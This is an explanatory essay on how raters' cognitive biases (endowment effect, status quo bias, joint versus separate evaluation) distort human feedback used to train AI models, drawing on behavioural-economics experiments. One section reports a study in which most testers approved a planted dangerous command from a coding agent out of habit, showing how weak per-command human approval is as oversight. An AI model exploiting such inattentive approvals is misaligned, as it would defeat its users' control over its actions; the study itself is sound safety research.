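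A more flexible method is to adjust how much each label counts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from β, the measure of reliability in the choice formula. Developers usually use one value of β for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate D, the probability that a bias influenced a particular choice, and set β separately for each comparison:

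β = σ(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.95 for a choice with a 20% chance of bias and 0.05 for one with an 80% chance.

Suppose three raters make a biased choice of one response and a fourth makes an unbiased choice of the other. With any fixed β, the reward model learns to prefer the biased response because three of the four raters chose it. If β is instead 0.05 for each biased choice and 0.95 for the unbiased one, the reward model starts to learn the minority's answer. Starting from equal scores, the three biased choices together push the model toward their response with a strength of about 0.14, while the unbiased choice pushes it toward the other with a strength of 0.95.

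In the main test, the researchers used questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias and made three out of four training labels favour the biased answer. A model trained with the adjusted β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.8% for models trained with a fixed β and 42.4% for the model before this training. The gain depended on whether the language model could recognize the bias. The rate of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time.

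The researchers generated the biased labels themselves, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on the mixture of biases in real raters' answers. They also knew which answer was unbiased, and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model where its judgments were backwards. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about a woman named Linda, in which people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

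Preferences between AI responses often have no right answer. If a rater accepts a blunt condolence letter when reading it alone but prefers a warmer one in a comparison, we can't tell by logic which answer the bias affected. Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies behind the biased one, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. Loomes and Pogrebna treat neither choices nor stated values as the true preference. Ghafouri and colleagues add that no correction can recover a preference from someone who never had one. A developer must therefore decide which answer to treat as the standard before correcting for the question's influence on raters. For the letter, that might mean asking the people who would receive it, since they would see only one letter.

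## Whether the endowment effect reaches people who judge AI output

When someone drafts a condolence letter and asks an AI model to improve it, accepting the model's edit means giving up some of their own words. Because of the endowment effect, the writer may demand more of the edit than would a paid annotator who had no part in writing the letter. The annotator could therefore prefer the edited version even though the writer finds the edit unacceptable.

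### Selling, choosing and buying a mug

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) reports the best-known evidence for the effect. In its first experiment, with 44 students at Cornell University, every second student received a coffee mug that cost $6 in the campus bookstore. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the other students marked whether they would buy. Since seating decided who got a mug, the two groups should have valued the mugs about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The students made between one and four trades in each of four rounds, one of which counted for real. The median owner asked for $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75.

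The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for a stated amount of cash. They made 12, 11 and 10 trades in three rounds, and the researchers had expected 11 in each. The students therefore understood the procedure and didn't mind the trouble of trading. A token is useful only for the cash it brings, so selling one for more than that amount doesn't feel like a loss.

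A seller gives up a mug and a buyer gives up money, so reluctance to part with either could produce the gap. To separate the two explanations, Kahneman and his co-authors added a third group, the choosers, who owned no mug and marked whether they would rather receive a mug or each sum of money. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or the money, and differed only in that the sellers already had the mug.

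| Median value of the mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

In both experiments, sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did. Choosers' and buyers' valuations were much closer, so most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from reluctance to give up the mug.

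Ownership can also change which of two things people prefer. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment that Knetsch published in 1989, in which one class of students received a mug and could later exchange it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class received the chocolate and could exchange it for a mug, and a third simply chose between the two. In the first class, 89% ended up with a mug, compared with 10% in the second and 56% in the third. If the classes were otherwise alike, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever item they received. The classes differed in how they ranked the two items, and no prices were involved. However, some students may have taken the gift as a hint about which item was better, or found it awkward to hand back.

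### How loss aversion separates the prices

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, explain such results by assuming that losses affect people's preferences more than gains do. They call this loss aversion. *Exploring the Nature of Loss Aversion* gives their value function for one attribute of an option, which could be the number of mugs a person has or the amount of money:

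R(x) = u(x) − u(x₀) if x is at or above x₀

R(x) = λ(u(x) − u(x₀)) if x is below x₀

Here x is what the person ends up with, x₀ is their reference point and u is the value they would place on each amount if gains and losses counted equally. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2, losing $5 matters as much as gaining $10. The person adds up R over all the attributes and takes the option with the highest total. (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the training method for single responses marked good or bad, borrows a value function of this kind.)

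Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, show how the function puts the selling price above the buying price. Suppose the mug is worth v dollars to a person, and P is the price at which they don't mind whether they trade:

1. A seller gains P dollars and loses a mug. The total is P − λv, which is zero when P = λv.
2. A buyer gains a mug and loses P dollars. The total is v − λP, which is zero when P = v/λ.
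3. A chooser loses nothing and gains either the mug or the money, so P = v.

With v = $3.50 and λ = 2, the seller's price is $7.00, the chooser's is $3.50 and the buyer's is $1.75. The experiment with price tags produced almost exactly these numbers, but v and λ come from its sellers' and choosers' prices, so only the buyers' $2.00 tests the prediction. The other experiment fits less well. Its sellers' and choosers' prices imply a λ of about 2.3 and a buying price of $1.37, but its buyers offered $2.87, apparently because they didn't experience spending a few dollars as a loss.

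The function also explains the mugs and chocolate. Suppose a student values the mug at $3 and the chocolate at $4. Given a choice between them, the student takes the chocolate. But if the student already owns the mug, trading it would bring a gain of 4 and a loss of 2 × 3, for a total of −2, so the student keeps the mug.

### Explanations without loss aversion

Critics of this account argue that people ask a high price because they misunderstand the task or because sellers usually benefit from starting high. In most experiments of this kind, starting high is a mistake. Researchers often use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a participant states a price and a random draw then sets the real one. Suppose an owner values a mug at $4 but asks for $6. If the draw is $5, the owner keeps a mug worth $4 to them instead of getting $5. Kahneman and colleagues used random prices in one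 experiment, explained to participants that honesty was in their interest, and still found median prices of $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

Plott and Zeiler (2005) thought an explanation might not be enough. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, they combined the precautions from earlier studies, including anonymity, extensive training and practice, and found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs. Zeiler and the legal scholar Gregory Klass later directed the same criticism at lawyers who rely on the endowment effect.

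But Plott and Zeiler's participants had also traded lotteries, and the gap remained for those. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) point this out, and their own experiments confirmed both results. Plott and Zeiler (2011) reply that they set out to examine earlier experiments on goods such as mugs and candy bars, and that procedures can make the gap for those goods appear or disappear. Procedures like theirs don't always remove it, however. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used extensive training and paid practice rounds and still found a gap for mugs, even among people who had never made a plainly losing choice in those rounds.

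Another explanation is that people hate bad deals. Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick published this theory in 2012, and the research blog Data Colada describes it. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone and costs $6 in the shops. They won't pay more than $3 for it, but if they already own it, they don't want to sell it for $3 when the shops charge twice that. The theory fits the Cornell experiment, where the median owner asked for $5.25, close to the shop price of $6.

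In *A Test of Weaver & Frederick’s (2012) Account of the Endowment Effect* (2015), Data Colada asked 320 people what they would pay for a pen. It then told them that the retail price was half their buying price, equal to it or double it, and asked for their selling price. A gap between buying and selling prices appeared only when the retail price was higher than the buying price. Loss aversion alone doesn't predict this, because losing a pen is the same loss regardless of its retail price.

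Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020), in *The Endowment Effect*, tried to separate the loss of an object from the act of selling it. Some participants owned a pen and named a price at which they would sell it. Others named the price they would pay for one. A third group received a pen and said how much they would pay to keep it.

Loss aversion predicts that people will pay more to keep a pen than to buy one. If the pen is worth v and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, an owner would pay v to keep it, because paying and losing the pen are both losses, while a buyer would pay only v/λ. If people don't feel spending as a loss, the two prices become λv and v. Either way, the owner would pay λ times as much as the buyer, or twice as much if λ is 2. In the experiment, the two prices were about the same, and both were far below the selling price. Smitizsky and colleagues conclude that people price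 strategically when they sell and that loss aversion plays no part. That conclusion depends on participants having believed that the pen was theirs, and people who are told they must pay to keep a gift may decide it was never a gift.

Raters of AI output don't name prices, so if the endowment effect comes entirely from bargaining habits or shop prices, it should disappear when they judge text. If it comes from a dislike of giving things up, it should remain, at least for people whose own text is at stake.

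### Two prices from the same person

In most of these experiments each person either buys or sells, so the results can't show whether the people who would pay the most also ask the most. Chapman and colleagues had everyone do both. Their four surveys, between 2015 and 2020, covered 4,000 US adults and used two kinds of lottery ticket. One kind gave a 50% chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, and otherwise nothing. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68% when buying, which would be $4.50 and $3.40 for that ticket. The selling price was higher for 58% of people, the buying price was higher for 30%, and the two were equal for 12%.

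The surveys also measured loss aversion directly, for instance by asking what sure amount people considered as good as an even chance of winning or losing 5,000 points. If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, the people who most dislike such gambles should have the largest gaps between their two prices. Two of the three measures had almost no relationship with the gap. On the third, more loss-averse people had smaller gaps. There were hints of the predicted pattern among students and people with very high scores on an intelligence test, and Chapman and colleagues cite a German study that found it for a physical object. In the general population, though, loss aversion toward gambles explains the gap poorly.

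They also found that the two prices were barely related, with a correlation across people of −0.11 after correction for measurement error. Noisy answers don't explain this, because people's answers to the same type of question about two different lotteries correlated at 0.64 or more. The correlation between the two prices was 0.16 among students at the University of Pittsburgh and 0.32 among the 5% of people with the highest intelligence scores. An earlier version, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think* (2017), reports a correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with students. Many AI raters are well educated and may resemble these groups, but even a correlation of 0.32 means that one price explains only about 10% of the variation in the other.

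For AI training, this weak correlation matters more than the gap itself. Suppose three people would pay $2, $3 and $4 for a ticket. If each asks $1.50 more when selling, their selling prices are $3.50, $4.50 and $5.50. The order stays the same, and a developer who knew one set of prices could calculate the other. With a correlation near zero, the selling prices could instead be $5.50, $3.50 and $4.50, so the person who would pay the least asks the most.

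Similarly, if owners were all stricter than strangers by the same amount, a developer could collect judgments from annotators and raise the threshold. But if people's strictness as owners is only weakly related to their strictness as strangers, no single adjustment works, and a threshold estimated from one kind of judgment can't correct the other. Because users usually judge different edits, these differences in strictness can also reverse the order of the edits, as in the earlier example of strict and lenient raters.

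But the correlation is across people who priced the same tickets, so it doesn't show that one person would rank several goods differently as a buyer and as a seller. Suppose each person adds a personal markup to everything they sell and takes an unrelated personal discount from everything they buy. Their buying and selling prices could then be uncorrelated across people, even though everyone would rank a good mug above a chipped one in both roles. To find out whether the ranking changes, researchers would need to have the same people buy and sell many different goods.

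Cautious utility, a theory that Chapman and colleagues consider a good fit for their results, predicts that two goods can rank in one order by buying price and the opposite order by selling price. According to the theory, people are often unsure what a thing is worth to them, so they sell only at the top of the range they consider possible and buy only at the bottom. Suppose someone thinks a familiar mug is worth $4 to $5 and an unfamiliar gadget $3 to $6. They would pay more for the mug ($4 against $3) but ask more for the gadget ($6 against $5). The gap between the two prices grows with uncertainty, so the order can reverse when one good is less familiar than the other.

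### What a rater owns

A paid annotator who compares two responses owns neither and loses nothing whichever wins, much like the choosers in the mug experiments. The same is true of a chatbot user who picks between two new answers. The endowment effect therefore predicts no difference between these raters' acceptability judgments and their comparisons, so any difference must have another cause.

The prediction changes when an AI model proposes to replace text or code that the user wrote. The user is then closer to a seller who is offered an edit instead of money. If the user treats the original as a single object, as with a mug, ownership only raises the threshold that every edit has to pass, and the user and annotators disagree only about how high that threshold should be. But Tversky and Kahneman's function applies to each attribute separately, and an edit can improve one quality of a text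 while harming another. The table shows three edits to the same letter. The annotator counts gains and losses equally, while the writer doubles the losses (λ = 2).

| Edit | Change in clarity | Change in personal voice | Value to annotator | Value to writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | +2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Heavy | +3 | −2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The annotator would choose the heavy edit over the light one, but the writer would choose the light one and probably refuse the heavy one. With the unedited letter as the threshold, the acceptance formula gives a 73% chance that the annotator would accept the heavy edit and a 27% chance that the writer would. Their rankings would still differ under any other shared threshold. A model trained on annotators' comparisons would therefore learn to rewrite more heavily than writers want, while one trained on writers'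 acceptances would learn to change less of the original.

The writer's answer may not be the better training target. Suppose the heavy edit is already in the letter and the writer now regards that version as their own. Going back would gain 2 in voice and lose 3 in clarity. Because losses count double, the total would be −4, and the writer would refuse, just as most students kept whichever item they had received. Cursor tracks whether its agent's edits stay in users' code, and the endowment effect predicts that this signal would favour heavy edits that the same users would have refused if asked first.

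Code completion mixes the two positions. Programmers who accept new lines give up little except the chance to type something else, but those who accept a rewrite of their earlier lines give up their own work. Loss aversion predicts that they will accept rewrites less often than additions of equal quality. A developer who compared the two acceptance rates could then wrongly conclude that a model was worse at rewriting code than at adding it.

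There are several reasons to expect a weaker endowment effect for text and code than for mugs. Kahneman and colleagues point out that an owner won't hesitate to sell something if a perfect substitute is available for less. An undo button similarly lets people recover the original after giving it up. Kahneman and colleagues also expect no effect for goods that people hold only to resell. A programmer may similarly see routine code as a means to a working product, but the writer of a personal letter probably doesn't see the letter that way. In informal pilot studies, Kahneman and colleagues found that the effect was more consistent when people physically held the object than when they only had a right to receive it later.

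The endowment effect may not require ownership. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, people's selling prices were related to how much sure money they considered as good as a given lottery, while their buying prices were related to which lottery they considered as good as a given sum. One explanation is that people treat whichever option stays fixed throughout a list of choices as if they already had it. An annotator who compares one draft with a series of alternatives might likewise treat the draft as a possession.

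The experiments described above used mugs, pens, chocolate and lottery tickets. None asked people to accept changes to their own writing or code, so applying the results to AI suggestions is extrapolation. Records of accepted and rejected suggestions can't show on their own whether the endowment effect makes authors reject edits, because authors also know things that strangers don't. A programmer may reject a tidy edit because it breaks something elsewhere in the project, and a letter writer may reject one that removes a private joke.

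A better test would give each writer equally long briefings on their own draft and a stranger's, then show them edits of similar quality to both. The writer would judge some edits alone and compare others with the original. Loss aversion predicts that writers will be stricter about edits to their own drafts, especially when an edit removes something they value. Cautious utility predicts that the difference will be largest when writers are unsure whether the edit is an improvement. Explanations based on bargaining habits or avoiding bad deals predict little or no difference, because there is no price to negotiate or compare with a shop's.

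### Language models as buyers and sellers

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether the models show the same effect. Researchers have tested them with versions of the mug question since at least 2023, when *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* asked GPT-3.5 to imagine a coin collector who owns one of the only two copies of a rare coin and has just found the other. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) used a test closer to the original experiments. One prompt tells a model that it owns an asset and asks for the lowest price it would accept, and another asks for the highest price it would pay for the same asset.

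*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked several open models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, the same two questions about ordinary consumer goods. With neutral wording, every model tested set its selling price below its buying price, the opposite of the usual human result. The words "minimum" and "maximum" in the questions may have lowered the selling prices and raised the buying prices, though similar questions don't usually have that effect on people. These were small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

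If the result holds for AI judges of edits, the judges won't reproduce a writer's reluctance to give up their own words, even when prompted to imagine being the writer. Their labels would be closer to an annotator's, or might even favour change. But pricing an imaginary mug is very different from judging a rewritten paragraph, so this also needs a direct test.

Models' ratings and choices can also diverge when ownership isn't involved. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten language models how they would feel about gaining or losing various sums of money and had them make decisions. The ratings were systematic but did not fully match the choices. They followed a curve, but became almost proportional to the sums when models could use other ratings as reference points.

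The paper considers two possible reasons why models might describe gains too favourably. Training on the responses people prefer may reward positive language, and human writing may be more positive than human experience. In either case, a model could write fluently about how much losses hurt without giving them extra weight when it judges an edit. A developer who wants an AI judge to stand in for a text's owners would need to compare its verdicts with real owners' decisions on the same edits.

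## Whether approval follows what is already in place

People may favour an option just because it is the current one, even when nobody owns it, as with a city's budget or this month's version of an app. If raters have this status quo bias, they will approve of some responses because those responses are familiar, and a model trained on that approval will learn to keep doing what it already does.

### Choices with and without a current option

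Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, a safety commission had to divide its budget between research on cars and research on highways. Some students read a neutral version, in which no split was in place yet. Others read that the commission already used one of the splits and could keep it or change it. Each question had two to four options, and each student saw only one version of a given question.

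For 46 of the 66 options, the share of students who chose the option was highest when it was the current one, lower in the neutral version, and lowest when another option was current. Many groups had only about 20 students, so the individual figures are rough.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans. They found the bias in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but little sign of it when people chose the colour of a car. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had a chatbot put three of the questions to 1,100 people, with two options each. The table compares two of the questions with the original study. (The paper's text and figures disagree about the third, on investments.)

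| Option | Study | Chosen when current | Chosen when neutral | Chosen when the other option is current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 budget split, not 50–50 | Samuelson and Zeckhauser | 61% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–40 budget split, not 50–50 | Pilli and Nallur | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| Job at the more prestigious college | Samuelson and Zeckhauser | 80% | 74% | 21% |
| Job at the more prestigious college | Pilli and Nallur | 70% | 55% | 53% |

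Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized their data with two formulas:

share when current = 0.17 + 0.83 × (neutral share)

share when another option is current = 0.83 × (neutral share)

These are the shares we would see if 17% of people always kept the current option and the other 83% chose as if there were no current option. People may not divide this way, but the assumption makes the effect of the bias easy to see. If two options are equally popular, the current one wins by about 59% to 41%. A new option needs 60% support in a neutral comparison to tie. With four equally popular options, the current one gets 38% and each of the others gets 21%.

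The students had nothing at stake, but similar gaps appear in real decisions. Xiao and colleagues cite a 1993 study of car insurance in two US states. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and only 20% did. Drivers in the two states may differ in other ways, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

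### Why people keep the current option

One explanation is loss aversion, since people who switch give up what the current option offers. Another is that switching takes money or effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to rule this out, for instance by telling students that taxes and fees on changing an investment were insignificant, and still found the bias. But people can imagine difficulties that a question doesn't mention, such as having to make new friends after changing jobs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that they found so little bias for the car because changing its colour took only a word to the dealer. People also tend to have firm opinions about colours, and the bias is weaker when preferences are strong. The replication wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

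People may also keep the current option to avoid a hard decision. Comparing investments takes effort, and people often regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting than if they did nothing.

Finally, Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016), in *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, argue that people always notice the current option but may overlook some alternatives. In their experiment, people chose between lotteries, and each person's first choice became the current option in a second round. Some people who gave up the current lottery when there were few alternatives kept it when there were many. Loss aversion alone can't explain this, because a longer list doesn't make the better alternatives any worse.

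In a second experiment, when the current option was a somewhat risky lottery, some people chose a much riskier one that they would not otherwise have chosen. Neither inattention nor avoidance explains this result, because either would lead people to keep the current option or choose as usual. Dean and colleagues conclude that a current option affects both what people notice and what they prefer.

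The explanations predict bias among AI raters under different conditions. Inattention should matter little when there are only two responses to read, and avoidance should matter most when the responses are long or technical. The effort of switching affects users who must get used to a new version, but not annotators who will never use it, and a user who prefers the old version for that reason isn't making a mistake.

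### Marking good responses and flagging bad ones

An interface can create a default even if it doesn't label any response as the current one. If a rater ticks the acceptable responses in a list, any response left unmarked counts as unacceptable. If the rater instead crosses out the unacceptable ones, any response left unmarked counts as acceptable. In principle, the two procedures should produce the same list of acceptable responses.

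In the two studies in *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), by the psychologists Yaniv and Schul, people answered questions that had several possible answers, either by including the likely ones or by eliminating the unlikely ones. They kept significantly more answers when eliminating, and their accuracy was higher. The pair's *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000) extended this to realistic career decisions. People who removed unsuitable options kept more than people who picked suitable ones, and the procedure mattered most for middling options.

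Yaniv and Schul propose that each procedure implies a different status quo and so a different criterion. People who pick options start with none and add one only if they have a good reason, while people who eliminate options start with all of them and need a good reason to remove one. A middling option gives no strong reason to do either, so people leave it out when picking and keep it when eliminating.

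The acceptance formula reproduces this pattern if the threshold is higher for marking than for flagging. Suppose the strict rater's threshold from the first section, 1.5, applies to marking and the lenient rater's, 0.5, applies to flagging. Switching from marking to flagging raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points for the first response, 24 for the second and 15 for the third. The second changes most because its quality is halfway between the two thresholds. The order of the responses stays the same, so this is a disagreement about level. As with strict and lenient raters, a developer who pools the labels can still get the order wrong unless each procedure has its own threshold.

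Skipped responses are harder to correct for. Suppose attentive raters would accept a long response 70% of the time and a short one 60% of the time, but 40% of raters skip the long one. If raters mark good responses, skips count as rejections and the long response's acceptance rate falls to 42%. If they flag bad responses, skips count as acceptances and the rate rises to 82%. The two procedures therefore rank the responses in opposite orders, and the developer can correct the labels only by recording who read each response.

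### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stated approval can also change after people have lived with something. In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city. It ended the trial in July, held a referendum in September and brought the charge back permanently in 2007.

Support had been falling while the charge was only a plan. Polls by the Centre for Transport Studies found under 30% in favour in 2005, 47.5% in 2006 and 67% of those with an opinion in 2012 (Global Highways, 2012). Other polls show the same rise at somewhat different levels. Just before the trial, 34% said they would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge, according to TransportXtra. The last poll taken during the trial found 54% support for it (Access Magazine, 2016). In the referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge.

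Seeing Stockholm's congestion charge work seems to explain little of the rise in support for it. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%, but Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, analysed six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found that beliefs about the charge's effects had changed little, while support had risen in every group. Those beliefs and people's own costs and benefits strongly predicted who supported the charge at any one time, but explained only a minor part of the change. People seem not to have noticed more than half of the change in their own attitudes.

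Other things changed besides the introduction of the charge. Before the trial, 3% of newspaper articles about it were positive and 39% negative. Once it began, 42% were positive and 22% negative. The political parties stopped arguing about whether to have a charge and began discussing how to spend the money. Eliasson also thinks that people with no firm opinion on a new issue borrow one from a familiar issue, so support may have grown as they came to see the charge as an environmental measure instead of a tax.

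Comparisons with other cities suggest that experience mattered. Attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, resembled those in Stockholm before its trial, and Eliasson reports that experience was the only factor found that could explain why Stockholm's later attitudes differed. Edinburgh voted before trying a charge, and a clear majority rejected it, according to the campaign group T&E's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. These comparisons can't separate familiarity from the changes in politics and news coverage that came with it. A preference for the current arrangement is also not enough to explain Stockholm's referendum result, because the city had already switched the charge off.

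A developer who surveys users about a planned change to a chatbot could face the same problem. A majority might reject the change beforehand and approve of it a year after its release, even if the chatbot behaved exactly as the survey described. The developer would then have to decide which answer to train on.

### Approval that depends on what the learner did before

People in Stockholm came to approve of what was already in place. But when people teach a learner, they can come to approve less of what it already does, because they expect it to improve.

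MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on how a learner already behaves. Online participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task and showed examples. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise). The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, it always took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

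| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the third round |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't, though the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. This effect differs from the drift caused by bad examples becoming rare, because participants were comparing the dog's behavior with its own past behavior.

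MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback with the advantage function:

advantage = (quality of the action) − (average quality of what the learner currently does)

Suppose three actions have qualities of 0, 1 and 2. The middle action has an advantage of +1 when the learner always takes the worst action, but −1 when it always takes the best, and the best action then has an advantage of 0. If a developer trained a reward model on both early praise for the middle action and later neutral feedback on the best one, the model would score the middle action higher.

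The feedback causes much less trouble if it changes the policy immediately. Action probabilities must add up to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every action's feedback does not, on average, change the direction of the update. MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm called COACH on this principle and used it to teach a robot five behaviours. They regard the shifting feedback as good teaching because it always shows the learner which way to improve. Cursor retrains on reactions to the latest version of its model, which should give similar protection.

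*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from images in the game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn poorly from three kinds of feedback, including advantages, and proved that a modified version converges for all three. Neither result shows how often people who judge chatbots give policy-dependent feedback. Annotators often don't know which version of a model wrote a response, so they can't easily compare it with that version's past responses, but someone who has used the same assistant for months can.

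### Permission requests

Coding agents ask for approval many times a day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has by default asked users before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users agree with the requests or are clicking from habit, because a careful user would also approve nearly every request if nearly every command were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

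This is good evidence of habit, though the testers were working in a practice environment and had less to lose than someone protecting their own files. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

The results imply that an approval carries very little information. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.9%, while a rejection raises it to 4.4%. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) makes the related point that agents in training learn little from feedback when nearly all of it is the same.

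Habit can also reverse the ranking of two commands. Suppose 83% of users approve automatically early in a session and 95% do so late in it, and only the remaining users judge the command. If those users would accept an early command 60% of the time and a late one 50% of the time, the recorded approval rates are about 93% and 97.5%, so the less acceptable command appears better. A developer who wanted to train on these approvals could plant harmless test commands, as Anthropic did, to estimate how attentive users were at each point.

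Users reject some things more often, including 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and have larger consequences. Users may also reject a plan just to request a small change, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure habit alone.

### Comparisons with the current version

Comparisons avoid these defaults only if raters can't tell which response is the current one. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a new response when neither response is labelled. If the other response is labelled "current version", Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula predicts that the new one's share will fall to 46%, so it would lose. The label would change the winner only if the new response's unlabelled share is between 50% and 60%, which corresponds to a quality gap of up to 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

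AI judges may respond to such labels too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes moving the status quo label from one option to the other to see whether the model's preference follows it. Pilli and Nallur asked language models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 to predict each participant's choice from that person's background and conversation. The models reproduced the human bias, but they were imitating people, and a model that gives its own verdict may behave differently.

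Developers can remove the label, or put it on one response for half of the raters and on the other response for the rest. With the second method, the new response in the example would win 54% of the time on average, close to its neutral share.

Whether to remove the label depends on what the developer wants to know. Before replacing its original drink in the 1980s, Coca-Cola ran blind taste tests in which people preferred the new recipe by a large margin. The old recipe, sold again as Coke Classic, later outsold the new one by three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser blame the company for ignoring how people would react when they knew which drink was which. Blind comparisons can similarly show which response people like better, but a developer who wants to know whether users will accept a replacement needs to tell them it is a replacement.

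## Whether judging one response at a time changes the order

A response can look better or worse because of what appears beside it, even if nothing on the page marks it as the current version. Psychologists call it joint evaluation when a person sees the options together and separate evaluation when a person sees each one alone. People sometimes rank the same two options one way in joint evaluation and the opposite way in separate evaluation. This reversal can occur even when the question stays the same, whereas the question changes when people choose one bet but put a higher price on another.

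Raters evaluate AI responses jointly when they compare them, but usually separately when they judge acceptability. If this difference causes the two labels to order responses differently, changing the acceptability threshold won't make the orders agree.

### Features that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students in Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw just one, but all of them named the salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

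| Candidate | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grades of 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The experienced candidate's lead in the joint condition was not statistically significant, but the change between the two conditions was.

Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a good grade was but not how many KY programs was a lot. When he asked how well they could judge each feature, on a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), they averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience. Students who saw one candidate therefore relied on grades, while those who saw both could tell that 70 programs was far more than 10. According to the evaluability hypothesis, features that are hard to judge alone gain weight in joint evaluation relative to those that are easy to judge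 alone.

AI responses have both kinds of feature. Suppose one answer to a medical question covers nine of the ten points a patient needs but reads clumsily, while another covers five and reads smoothly. A rater who sees both gives the first 2.0 for coverage and the second 1.0, plus 0.6 for its smooth style, so the first wins by 2.0 to 1.6. A rater who sees only one answer may not know how many points to expect, and may give 1.5 for coverage to either answer. The second answer then wins by 2.1 to 1.5.

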